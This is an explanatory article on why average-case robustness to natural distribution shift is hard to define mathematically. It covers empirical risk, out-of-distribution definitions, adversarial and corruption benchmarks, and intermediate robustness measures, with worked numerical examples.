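# Average-case robustness to natural distribution shift, and why it is hard to define mathematically

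## Distribution shift and the three meanings of "average case"

In machine learning, distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data the model is later used on. For example, a hospital may install a diagnostic model that another hospital developed, or a wildlife survey may move its cameras to a new valley. Researchers call a shift natural when it arises from how the data came about and nobody has deliberately altered the examples. Models often lose accuracy under natural shifts, and a model that loses little is loosely called robust.

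Robustness to natural distribution shift is hard to define exactly. When an attacker can alter each input within stated limits, the accepted definition of robustness is the model's loss under the worst alteration those limits allow. Natural shifts have no attacker, and the worst imaginable case usually matters less than the conditions a model will ordinarily meet, so people ask for robustness "on average" or "in the average case". That phrase has at least three meanings, and each requires different knowledge about the world.

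*Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) describes what medical researchers call the Harvard-Stanford problem: a scoring function that one hospital develops on its own patients can work markedly worse at another hospital. The causes include differences in how hospitals collect specimens, such as their methods and batches of chemicals, and differences in patients' diets, environmental exposures and genes. Hospitals could avoid the immediate problem by using only their own models, but rural clinics rarely have enough data to develop one, so they must rely on a model from elsewhere.

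### Training data, test data and risk

Write x for an input, such as a patient's laboratory results, and y for its correct label, such as a diagnosis. The training distribution P is the probability distribution over pairs (x, y) from which the training data come. The test distribution Q is the corresponding distribution for the data that the model meets in use. A loss function ℓ assigns a penalty to each prediction, and the risk of a model f is its expected loss under a given distribution:

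$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

The simplest loss function is the 0-1 loss, which equals 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. Under this loss, risk is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the risk.

Developers would like a model with low risk, but they do not know P, let alone Q. They have N examples from P, and ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average loss on those examples:

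$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Its justification assumes that the examples are drawn independently from P and that future data will also come from P.

What the assumption buys is quite specific. Take a single model that someone fixed before collecting the data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent quantities, bounds the chance that the model's error rate on N examples differs from its true error rate under P by ε or more: that chance is at most 2exp(−2Nε²). Training, however, picks the model after looking at the data, so a useful bound has to hold for every candidate at once. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, sets out the usual remedy, which is to add up the failure probabilities of all the candidates. For a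 finite set H of candidate models, the following then holds for every f in H, with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\big|R_P(f) - \hat R(f)\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|H|) + \log(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

With a million candidates, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 3 percentage points. A neural network's weights are real-valued, so there are infinitely many candidates, and the classical extensions of the bound to infinite sets are often too loose to be informative for modern networks. Developers can avoid the problem by testing the finished model on fresh examples from P. The single-model inequality then applies, and the error rate measured on 10,000 fresh examples is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true rate, with 95% confidence.

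All of this concerns P. If Q is a different distribution, Zhao writes

$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P\to Q}(f),$$

where the last term is the price of changing distributions. The equation is true by definition, since the last term is simply the gap between the two risks, and it has no content until someone assumes something about Q. N does not appear in that term. A larger sample from P narrows the uncertainty about the model's risk under P and leaves the price of the shift exactly where it was.

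*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) points out that researchers routinely shuffle their data before splitting them into training and test sets. Shuffling makes the two distributions similar, which hides the effect of distribution shift. For example, the handwritten digits from NIST, the American standards agency, were written by different people under different conditions, but the popular MNIST version has similar mixes of writers in its training and test sets. A high score on MNIST is therefore good evidence of accuracy on new digits from the same mix of writers, but weak evidence of accuracy on digits from anyone else.

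### "Out-of-distribution" means only that Q differs from P

Data from a different distribution are usually called "out-of-distribution", or OOD. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard formal definition, in which test data are in-distribution when the joint distribution of inputs and labels is the same in training and testing, and out-of-distribution otherwise. This definition of OOD includes every distribution except the training distribution, so it covers both images from a camera with a little dust on its lens and data in which every label has been reversed.

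Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise this definition because it can lead researchers to believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. They separate four types of distribution (transformed, related, complement and synthetic) and ask researchers to state the scope of the shift they consider. The label OOD is also imprecise in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an OOD test may involve new starting states, a new way of observing states, new consequences of actions, new rewards or some combination, and that the label does not distinguish between them. For ordinary prediction, the terms covariate shift, label shift and concept shift supply some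 of the missing detail, because each names a part of the distribution that changes.

Q has to be restricted in some way because, as *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) observes, no model can generalise to test data that bear no resemblance to its training data. Even if only reasonable shifts are allowed, a single model will struggle to handle all of them together. Data from more sources do not necessarily help. Dwork and colleagues imagine a large set of hospitals with identical populations and one more hospital with a markedly different population. Data from the identical hospitals give little reason to expect good performance at the different one.

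Researchers often begin by sorting shifts by origin. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift natural if the test set relies only on unmodified images, and synthetic if someone has modified existing images specifically to test robustness. Simulated fog, added noise and adversarial perturbations are synthetic. ImageNetV2 is natural because researchers collected new photographs to reproduce the test set of ImageNet, a standard benchmark for recognising objects. The distinction carries over fairly easily to text or medical records, but it concerns where the examples came from, not the mathematical form of Q. Taori and colleagues also note that synthetic shifts are precisely defined, because somebody wrote down the modification, whereas natural changes in lighting, scene composition or types of object are not.

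### Averages over examples, perturbations and environments

If a developer reports that a model performs well in the average case without saying what the average is taken over, the report is incomplete.

The average may run over examples from one fixed test distribution, Q. It is then the risk under Q, and every ordinary test score is an average in this sense. To compute it, one must know which Q is meant and have labelled examples from it. A hospital with a few thousand labelled records of its own patients can estimate a purchased model's risk directly, using the single-model inequality above with Q in place of P. The only remaining uncertainty is sampling error, at least until the hospital's patients or equipment change.

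The average may instead run over random perturbations of each example. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define a classifier's corruption robustness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\Big],$$

where c is a corruption such as blur or snow and C is a set of corruptions with probabilities that approximate how often each occurs in the real world. They contrast this average with adversarial robustness, which concerns the most damaging small change. The contrast is easiest to see when the perturbation is a quantity δ that one adds to the input. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, set the two objectives side by side:

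$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\,\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\Big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

The left-hand expression draws δ from a known probability distribution r, while the right-hand one uses the worst δ in the perturbation set Δ, the specified set of changes the model must be robust to. The outer expectation is the same in both, so adversarial risk is also an average over examples, and "average case" and "worst case" here describe only the inner step. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, treat the two as ends of a sliding scale. Every point on that scale requires specifying the perturbations first, and the average case also requires their probabilities.

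Or the average may run over whole test distributions. Here the basic unit is an environment, meaning a source or condition of data collection with its own distribution, such as one hospital or one camera. A further probability distribution, Π, governs which environments turn up. *Learn to Expect the Unexpected* (2020) has a plain illustration: first draw a US state at random, then draw photographs taken in that state. With $R_e(f)$ for the risk in environment e, the quantity of interest is

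$$\mathbb{E}_{e\sim\Pi}\big[R_e(f)\big].$$

In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) describe this as the original formulation of the problem of generalising to unseen environments. They suggest that in medical imaging Π could describe candidate hospitals or possible changes to one hospital's set-up, but note that Π is often unknown in practice.

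These averages are easy to confuse because they are all expectations. If one draws an environment from Π, draws an example from it and then ignores which environment it came from, the examples follow a single mixture distribution, and the average risk over environments equals the ordinary risk under that mixture. Randomly perturbed examples also follow a single distribution. But averaging hides how errors cluster by environment, which matters to a clinic that sees examples from only one environment. As Eastwood and colleagues stress, a model with a good average over environments can perform quite poorly on large subsets of them.

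### Cows and camels

A small example with a basis in fact makes these differences concrete. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) shows an image-recognition system that recognised a cow in a pasture with 0.99 confidence. For cattle on a beach, its leading labels included "mammal", "water" and "beach", but not "cow". The paper's dataset came from twenty camera traps, and recognition systems trained on some camera locations generalised poorly to others. Arjovsky and colleagues turned the cow example into a thought experiment. If most pictures of cows show green pasture and most pictures of camels show desert, a network can get a low training error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels.

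This version of the example uses invented numbers. Cows and camels are equally common, and each animal stands on either grass or sand. Cows are usually on grass and camels on sand. A fraction m of the pictures show the unusual pairings, a cow on sand or a camel on grass, and m = 0.1 in the training distribution. Only m changes from place to place. The distribution of pictures within each pairing is the same everywhere, so a classifier's accuracy on each pairing stays fixed.

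Classifier A relies heavily on the background. It is right on 98% of usual pairings and 60% of unusual ones. Classifier B relies on it less and scores 92% and 80%. Weighting each figure by its share of the pictures gives

$$\text{accuracy of A} = 0.98(1-m) + 0.60m = 0.98 - 0.38m,$$

$$\text{accuracy of B} = 0.92(1-m) + 0.80m = 0.92 - 0.12m.$$

The two lines cross at m = 0.06/0.26, or about 0.23.

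| Share of unusual pairings, m | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0% | 92.0% |
| 0.1 (training) | 94.2% | 90.8% |
| 0.2 | 90.4% | 89.6% |
| 0.3 | 86.6% | 88.4% |
| 0.5 | 79.0% | 86.0% |
| 0.9 | 63.8% | 81.2% |

With a large enough sample, ERM will choose A from these two candidates. By the finite-set bound above, about 7,600 training pictures make that choice at least 95% certain, and more pictures from P make it more certain. But in a place where half the pictures show unusual pairings, A does 7 points worse than the other candidate.

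If Q is one known place, its value of m determines which classifier is better, with A better at m = 0.2 and B at m = 0.3. An average over random perturbations of the training pictures would not show which is better in a place with more cows on sand. Blurring a photograph, for example, does not change whether the cow is on grass or sand, so m stays at 0.1 however many blurred copies one tests. The scores might show which classifier copes better with blur.

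To average over environments, suppose the model will serve many places and Π describes how m varies among them. Both accuracies are linear in m, so each classifier's average accuracy depends only on the mean of m, and A has the higher average whenever that mean is below about 0.23. If m is 0 in half the places and 0.4 in the other half, the mean is 0.2 and A is ahead on average, by 90.4% to 89.6%, but it is behind in the places where m is 0.4, by 82.8% to 87.2%. If m is instead 0.1 in half the places and 0.5 in the rest, the mean is 0.3 and B has the higher average.

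Which classifier is more robust on average therefore depends on how often one expects each value of m to occur. The training pictures all come from a source with m = 0.1, so they provide no information about how m varies from place to place.

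## Robustness to specified perturbations, from the worst to the average

Robustness is easier to define when the expected change is a perturbation of individual inputs, such as noise added to a photograph, because researchers can specify exactly which changes to consider. They then score a model by its loss under the worst of those changes, its average loss over them, or a measure between the two.

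### The worst perturbation in a stated set

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The standard measure of a model's vulnerability to such inputs is the adversarial risk introduced earlier,

$$R_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell(f(x+\delta),y)\Big],$$

where Δ is the perturbation set. To compute it, one takes an example, finds the perturbation in Δ that causes the highest loss, records that loss, and averages the recorded losses over examples. Under 0-1 loss, an example counts as a mistake if even one perturbation in Δ fools the model, and robust accuracy is the share of examples that survive.

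For photographs, a common Δ contains every perturbation that changes each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. This set is an L∞ ball of radius 8/255. An L2 ball instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. The threat model consists of Δ and any assumptions about what the attacker knows.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) uses the same expression as a training objective. In this method, called adversarial training, an inner step searches for a damaging perturbation of each training example, and an outer step adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed examples. The usual search method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the input in a direction that raises the loss and returns it to Δ whenever it falls outside.

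Adversarial risk is precise because Δ is explicit, so anyone can check whether a given perturbation belongs to it. The definition also assumes that the correct label stays the same throughout Δ. That is reasonable for changes of 8 colour levels, but a large enough change can turn a handwritten 3 into an 8, in which case the model's answer should change too.

With Δ fixed, a single successful attack refutes the claim that no perturbation changes the model's answer on a given picture. A failed attack proves much less, since the search may have been poor. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, counted hundreds of papers on adversarial defences since 2014 but knew of only one whose robustness figures a third party had confirmed. Several of the failed defences had merely disrupted the gradients that attackers use in their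 searches. Computing robustness exactly is also NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

A certificate, by contrast, proves that no perturbation in Δ changes the answer on a particular input. Certificates are simple for linear classifiers. Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, with weights w, and predicts one class if the sum is positive and the other if it is negative. Changing every coordinate by at most ε can move the sum by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weighted sum is 0.9 and the absolute weights sum to 20, an L∞ perturbation of radius 8/255 can move it by at most 0.63, so the prediction is safe. At radius 12/255 the possible movement is 0.94, and an attack exists. For neural networks, certification methods usually calculate an upper bound on the damage. A low enough bound proves that the prediction is safe, but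 a high one may only mean that the bound is loose. True robust accuracy therefore lies somewhere between the share of examples with a certificate and the share that survive every attack tried.

### What a small ball leaves out

A small ball stands in for the changes people care about. A patch of grass and a patch of sand differ by far more than 8 colour levels, so a certificate for that ball does not cover a cow on a beach. Real attackers also have no reason to stay inside the ball. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons should give at least one realistic situation where those rules would apply.

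In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) measured how well training against one kind of attack protects against others. They trained 48 image classifiers against eight kinds of attack and tested them on others, including adversarially placed snow, fog and elastic warping. Their score is a model's accuracy under an attack as a percentage of the best accuracy they obtained by training against that same attack. Ordinary training scored 7.3 against L∞ attacks and averaged 14.0 against six attacks outside the usual L∞ and L2 balls. Training against L∞ perturbations of size 4 raised these scores to 72.1 and 42.3. Increasing the perturbation size to 16 raised the L∞ score to 89.1 but lowered the average on the other six to 37.5.

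A second limitation is that the outer expectation is still over examples from P. The inner maximum protects against changes to pictures that P might have produced, but it does not cover pictures from another source. The attacker can also be described as choosing the worst test distribution obtainable by moving every example of P a short distance, which makes adversarial risk closely related to the Wasserstein sets used for distribution shift. The limitation remains under this description, because the examples still start from P and move only a short distance.

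Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, measured how robust accuracy changes when the source of the images changes. They evaluated 706 models on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and on ImageNet. For each model, they compared robust accuracy on the original test set and on shifted versions, giving equal weight to four natural variants and to a set of synthetic corruptions. They used the attack each model had been trained against. Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 percentage points for CIFAR-10 models with L∞ training, 20 for those with L2 training and 27 for ImageNet models with L∞ training. The model with the highest robust accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test set fell from 70.7% to 44.4%, while its accuracy on unattacked images fell by less, from 93.2% to 76.0%. Some shifts caused much larger drops than the average, such as 38 points for CIFAR-10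 models on CIFAR10-R, one of the natural variants.

Better defences also raise robust accuracy under shift, but by less. On ImageNet, a ten-point gain in robust accuracy on the original images came with a gain of only about one point on images with added fog. Li and colleagues fitted linear trends to these relationships and extrapolated them to a hypothetical model with perfect robust accuracy on the original test set. Its predicted robust accuracy under shift was 66% and 71% in the two CIFAR-10 settings and 43% on ImageNet. These figures are rough because the extrapolation goes well beyond any existing model, but they give little reason to expect that progress on the original adversarial objective alone will solve the problem of shift.

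### The average perturbation needs a probability distribution

The average-case objective replaces the maximum over Δ with an expectation over random perturbations. It is much easier to estimate, since one can average the losses over randomly drawn perturbations instead of searching for the worst one. The difficulty is that it also requires a probability distribution over the perturbations.

The best-known attempt to measure average-case robustness is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built by applying 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's test photographs, each at five levels of severity. The types include several kinds of noise and blur, snow, fog, low contrast and compression. For each type c, they add up the model's error rates over the five severities and divide by the corresponding total for AlexNet, an older network that serves as a yardstick:

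$$\text{CE}_c(f) = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}(f)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}(\text{AlexNet})}.$$

The final score is the plain average of a model's errors on the 15 corruption types, each adjusted for AlexNet's error on that type, even though the paper's definition calls for weighting by real-world frequency. An extra percentage point of error on an easy corruption, such as a change in brightness, therefore worsens the score more than an extra point on a hard one, regardless of how often either occurs in real photographs.

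The choice of weights can change which model scores higher. Ford and colleagues compared an ordinary ImageNet classifier with one trained on images with Gaussian noise. Averaged over the five severities, noise training raised accuracy on noisy images from 40.3% to 67.5%, but lowered it on foggy ones from 60.0% to 54.0%. If a user's corrupted pictures are all either noisy or foggy, and a share p are noisy, the ordinary model's accuracy is (60.0 − 19.7p)% and the noise-trained model's is (54.0 + 13.5p)%. Noise training therefore raises the user's overall accuracy only if p is above about 0.18. The user cannot learn p from ImageNet-C, because it depends on their own cameras and weather.

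The same error rates can also be turned into different measures of robustness. ImageNet-C scores are relative to AlexNet's error on corrupted images, which is set to 100%. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich instead compared the *increase* in error from clean to corrupted images, ResNet-50 scored 105%. It made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images mostly because it was more accurate in general.

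Benchmark designers also choose which corruptions to include. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C has no occlusions, translations or rotations. Even for a listed corruption, accuracy can depend on details that a verbal description would leave out. Ford and colleagues' noise-trained model was 57% accurate on the most severe Gaussian noise when they added the noise in memory, but only 10% accurate on the published files, which contain the same corruption with light JPEG compression, a difference people can hardly see. Robustness to these synthetic corruptions does not necessarily carry over to natural shifts.

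### Errors in noise imply adversarial examples nearby

Random and adversarial versions of the same corruption can have very different effects. Kang and colleagues found that random fog and snow did little harm to their classifiers, while lighter snow with adversarially optimised flakes made them confidently misclassify images. Ford and colleagues nevertheless showed that average-case and worst-case robustness are closely linked, at least for Gaussian noise.

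Their argument starts with a linear classifier, whose decision boundary is a flat plane. Take a correctly classified image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of its n coordinates. If the classifier gets a fraction μ of the noisy copies wrong, with μ below one half, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is exactly

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

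where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For μ = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(μ) is about −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is at distance 0.23. The number of coordinates does not appear in the formula, but it does determine the length of the noise, which is typically σ√n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, which makes the typical length 5.54. The classifier is thus right on 99% of random perturbations of length 5.54 and wrong on a chosen perturbation less than a twentieth as long.

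Only movement towards the boundary can change a linear classifier's prediction. Random noise spreads its length over thousands of directions, and its component towards the boundary has a typical size of only σ. An attacker can put the whole perturbation into that direction.

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so the formula may not hold for them. Ford and colleagues tested it on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced 1% errors and the closest error that PGD could find. Most images fell near the linear prediction. They also applied the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for any classifier. It implies that if a fraction μ of the noisy copies of an image are errors, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. With σ = 0.1, the median distance can reach 0.5 only if the error rate in noise is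 at most about 3 in 10 million. Training on noise leaves the error rate far above this. One CIFAR-10 model reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but 77.5% on noisy test images.

The theorem concerns the points near noisy images. For clean images, the link between robustness to small perturbations and robustness to noise has been observed in particular networks, and it has exceptions. Adversarial training made one MNIST model more robust to small perturbations but not to noise. Training against small perturbations can even reduce accuracy under other corruptions. At the most severe level of contrast loss, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model had 55% accuracy, compared with 85% for the ordinary model.

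Ordinary test errors and adversarial errors also don't always look alike. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) studied an artificial visual task with a known correct boundary and enough training data to approximate an unlimited supply. The remaining test errors lay near the true boundary, on images that people also found difficult. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. About 90% of them disappeared when the attacker was limited to the kind of images the task generates. These findings fit Ford and colleagues' geometric result fairly well, because it links adversarial examples to errors on noisy images and allows a model to be nearly perfect on clean ones.

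### A scale from average to worst

The average can hide rare but serious failures, and the maximum can be dominated by perturbations that would almost never occur by chance. The sliding scale of Rice and colleagues runs between the two. For one example (x, y), with perturbations drawn from a probability distribution r, the score is the q-norm of the loss:

$$\|\ell\|_{q} = \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\big[\ell(f(x+\delta),y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}.$$

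At q = 1 this is the average loss. As q grows, high losses count for more, and in the limit only the highest loss matters. The limit ignores perturbations with probability zero under r, though, so it can be slightly weaker than a true maximum.

If 1% of perturbations cause a loss of 1 and the rest cause none, the score is $0.01^{1/q}$. The table compares this score with that of a model that has a loss of 0.1 under every perturbation.

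| q | Loss of 1 on 1% of perturbations | Loss of 0.1 on every perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.1 |

The first model is better on average by a factor of ten, the two tie at q = 2, and the second is better for larger q. The evaluator has to choose q as well as r.

For large q, simple random sampling gives poor estimates, because the score depends on high-loss perturbations that a random sample usually misses. Rice and colleagues get around this with an identity for the logarithm of the score:

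$$\log \|\ell\|_{q} = \frac{1}{q}\int_0^q \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_t}\big[\log \ell(f(x+\delta),y)\big]\,dt, \qquad p_t(\delta)\propto \ell(f(x+\delta),y)^t\, r(\delta).$$

The distribution $p_t$ equals r when t = 0 and puts more weight on damaging perturbations as t rises. The method draws perturbations as t moves from 0 to q, using a Markov chain, a standard way to sample from distributions that are hard to sample directly. It then takes the geometric mean of the losses. For an ordinarily trained MNIST model at q = 1000, random sampling gave an estimate of 0.27 and the new method gave 4.46. The higher estimate is more accurate here because random sampling misses the large losses.

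They then scored three CIFAR-10 models on perturbations spread uniformly over an L∞ ball of radius 0.03. Lower losses are better.

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1000 | Worst loss found by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| On random perturbations | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

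Adversarial training gave the worst model at q = 1 and the best at q = 100. At q = 10, it did better than ordinary training but worse than training on random perturbations. A developer who looked only at q = 1 and q = 100 would see that the ranking reverses, but not at which values of q the order changes.

Even at q = 1000, the ordinary model's score is far below its worst loss. For an image with exactly those two values, perturbations with a loss of 18 or more could fill less than one part in 10⁵⁰⁰ of the ball. A region only about 31% narrower than the ball in each of 3,072 coordinates has roughly that share of its volume. An attacker can therefore easily find perturbations that random sampling would almost never produce.

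### Ignoring a stated share of perturbations

Robey and colleagues object that q has no clear practical meaning: it is difficult to say what protection q = 10 gives a user. Their alternative, probabilistically robust learning, has the user state a fraction ρ of perturbations that the model may fail on. Under 0-1 loss, an example counts as a mistake only if more than that fraction cause errors:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big\{\Pr_{\delta\sim r}\big(f(x+\delta)\neq y\big) > \rho\big\}\Big].$$

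For other losses, they replace the maximum with the smallest number that the loss exceeds on at most a fraction ρ of perturbations. If 1% of perturbations cause a loss of 1 and the rest cause none, this number is 1 for any ρ below 0.01 and 0 for any ρ of 0.01 or more. This measure has a sharp threshold, whereas the q-norm changes gradually. It is easy to interpret, but it still depends on r.

The threshold is hard to optimise directly, so their training method minimises an upper bound on it called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. CVaR is the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of perturbations. In the same example with ρ = 0.05, a fifth of the worst 5% of perturbations have a loss of 1, so the CVaR is 0.2.

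Robey and colleagues also proved that, in a simple setting, the conflict between accuracy and robustness nearly disappears once ρ is above zero. The setting has two Gaussian classes in d dimensions and perturbations distributed uniformly over an L2 ball of radius ε. When ρ = 0, the gap between the best linear classifier's adversarial risk and the lowest achievable ordinary risk does not vanish as d grows, but for any fixed ρ above zero it shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. The geometry is the same as in Ford and colleagues' argument. In 3,072 dimensions, 99% of the ball's perturbations move an image less than about 0.04ε towards a given flat boundary, so protecting against them reduces accuracy very little. Nearly all the accuracy lost to full robustness comes from protecting against the remaining 1%.

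The experiments on CIFAR-10 used the L∞ ball of radius 8/255. The new method was 93.8% accurate on clean images, close to the 94.4% of ordinary training. It also classified 88.6% of test images correctly under at least 99% of perturbations, compared with 79.2% for ordinary training and 82.9% for the best adversarial method. Against PGD attacks, however, its accuracy was only 0.7%, compared with 50.0% for the best adversarial method. The new method is therefore useful to someone who faces random perturbations, but not to someone who faces an attacker.

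Later comparisons differ on which training method gives the best probabilistic robustness. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) evaluated 229 models and concluded that adversarial training usually beats methods designed for random perturbations, even on random perturbations. But their score excludes images that a model misclassifies before any perturbation, and adversarially trained models misclassify more of these clean images. Robey and colleagues' figures cover all test images. For four of the *PRBench* CIFAR-10 models, the table shows the reported score multiplied by clean accuracy, which approximates the share of *all* images that a model gets right both clean and under at least 99% of perturbations.

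| Training | Clean accuracy | Passing, among correctly classified images | Passing, among all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 89.8% | 85.2% |
| On random uniform noise | 94.2% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 92.6% | 83.2% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 98.0% | 82.2% |

The adversarially trained model drops from first to last. The benchmark's stated reason for its choice is that a model should get no credit for being "robustly wrong", but Robey and colleagues' formula gives none either, because it compares every prediction with the true label. The narrower score is a legitimate measure of how stable a model's correct answers are, but the last column is more informative for someone who must rely on the model for every image that arrives. That column also ranks plain noise training above CVaR, contrary to Robey and colleagues' own experiments, where noise training did no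 better than ordinary training. Differences in how the two groups trained their models evidently matter as much as the choice of objective.

Newer methods have shifted the trade-off without removing it. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) generates adversarial examples by a partly random search and gives less weight to the most extreme ones. On CIFAR-10 with a small network, compared with standard adversarial training, this raised the probability of a correct answer under the strongest random noise tested from 77.0% to 80.6% but lowered accuracy against PGD attacks from 45.8% to 32.5%. Under the weakest noise, the gain was only 0.3 points. At the weaker noise levels, the probabilities of a correct answer are well above the models' clean accuracy of about 82%, which suggests that they too cover only images the models already classify correctly.

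## Why natural shifts have no such specification

Every measure in the previous section starts from something a researcher wrote down, such as a perturbation set, a probability distribution over perturbations or a list of 15 corruptions. Nobody has written down the equivalent for natural shifts. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a review of adversarial robustness, observes that the adversarial problem has a proper formalisation, while robustness to distribution shift is more abstract and covers any change that preserves the meaning of the input. Raghunathan's *Beyond Adversaries* says that a threat model, a term from security, can capture some real-world shifts, but that in many cases no convenient one exists.

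### "Natural" describes the origin of the data

Taori and colleagues call a test set natural if its images are unmodified, whatever the mathematical form of Q. A photograph of real fog and a simulation of the same scene could be identical in every pixel, but only the photograph would count as natural.

The definition also leaves open whether a test measures the average or the worst case. Several of Taori and colleagues' natural tests report average accuracy on a new collection of photographs. Others use runs of video frames that look alike to people. For each run, the classifier gets credit only if it is right on the worst frame, which may be up to ten frames before or after a chosen one. The two distinctions are independent, and there are tests of all four kinds:

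| | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Accuracy on the new photographs of ImageNetV2 | Accuracy on the worst of several neighbouring video frames |
| Synthetic | Mean accuracy over the corruptions of ImageNet-C | Accuracy under PGD attacks |

The perturbation set in the worst-frame test is an exact list of neighbouring frames, so a natural shift can be defined precisely. But the list exists only because someone filmed the scene, and it contains only the changes that occurred within ten frames.

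ImageNet-A, another of the natural test sets, fits the table less neatly. It consists of downloaded, labelled pictures that a particular ResNet-50 network got wrong. The pictures are unmodified, but the selection was adversarial. That network fails on all of them by construction, whereas any other model's score is an ordinary average over a fixed test set. Filtering with a different network would have produced a different Q.

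### What a definition would need

An adversarial definition needs a perturbation set, and no known process generates one for most natural changes. Snowfall on a street scene, for example, has no formula like the one for rotation. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) describes real-world variation as often "virtually impossible to write down as a formal set of equations".

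The phrase "any change that preserves the meaning" does not give a usable perturbation set. For a cow picture, the set would contain every picture of a cow, and deciding which pictures belong would require a correct classifier for all possible pictures, which is what the developer is trying to build. The set is also far too large. If a classifier gets a single cow picture wrong, every cow picture counts as a failure, because the misclassified picture is in all of their perturbation sets. With two equally common classes, the risk can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and it would be 1 for practically every real classifier.

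An average requires the frequency of each change as well as the set of possible changes. Some conditions recur often enough to count. For example, a wildlife survey can record how many of its nights are foggy. But a hospital may replace its scanner once in many years, with a model that did not exist when the developer collected the training data, so past frequencies are little help. The probability distribution over environments, Π, is unknown for the same reason. Giving each condition equal weight does not solve the problem, because the weights then depend on how the evaluator divides up the conditions. Snow has a weight of one third if the categories are rain, fog and snow, but a total weight of one half if the evaluator splits it into light and heavy snow.

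Distance from P does not track how difficult a distribution is, so we cannot avoid listing the shifts by requiring good performance on every distribution within a certain distance of P. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives a simple counterexample. A network learns to distinguish cats from dogs, and the top-left pixel is red in every training picture but yellow in the test pictures. Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, is 1 here, the maximum possible, because no test picture could have come from P. Yet nobody would expect the change to make the pictures harder to classify.

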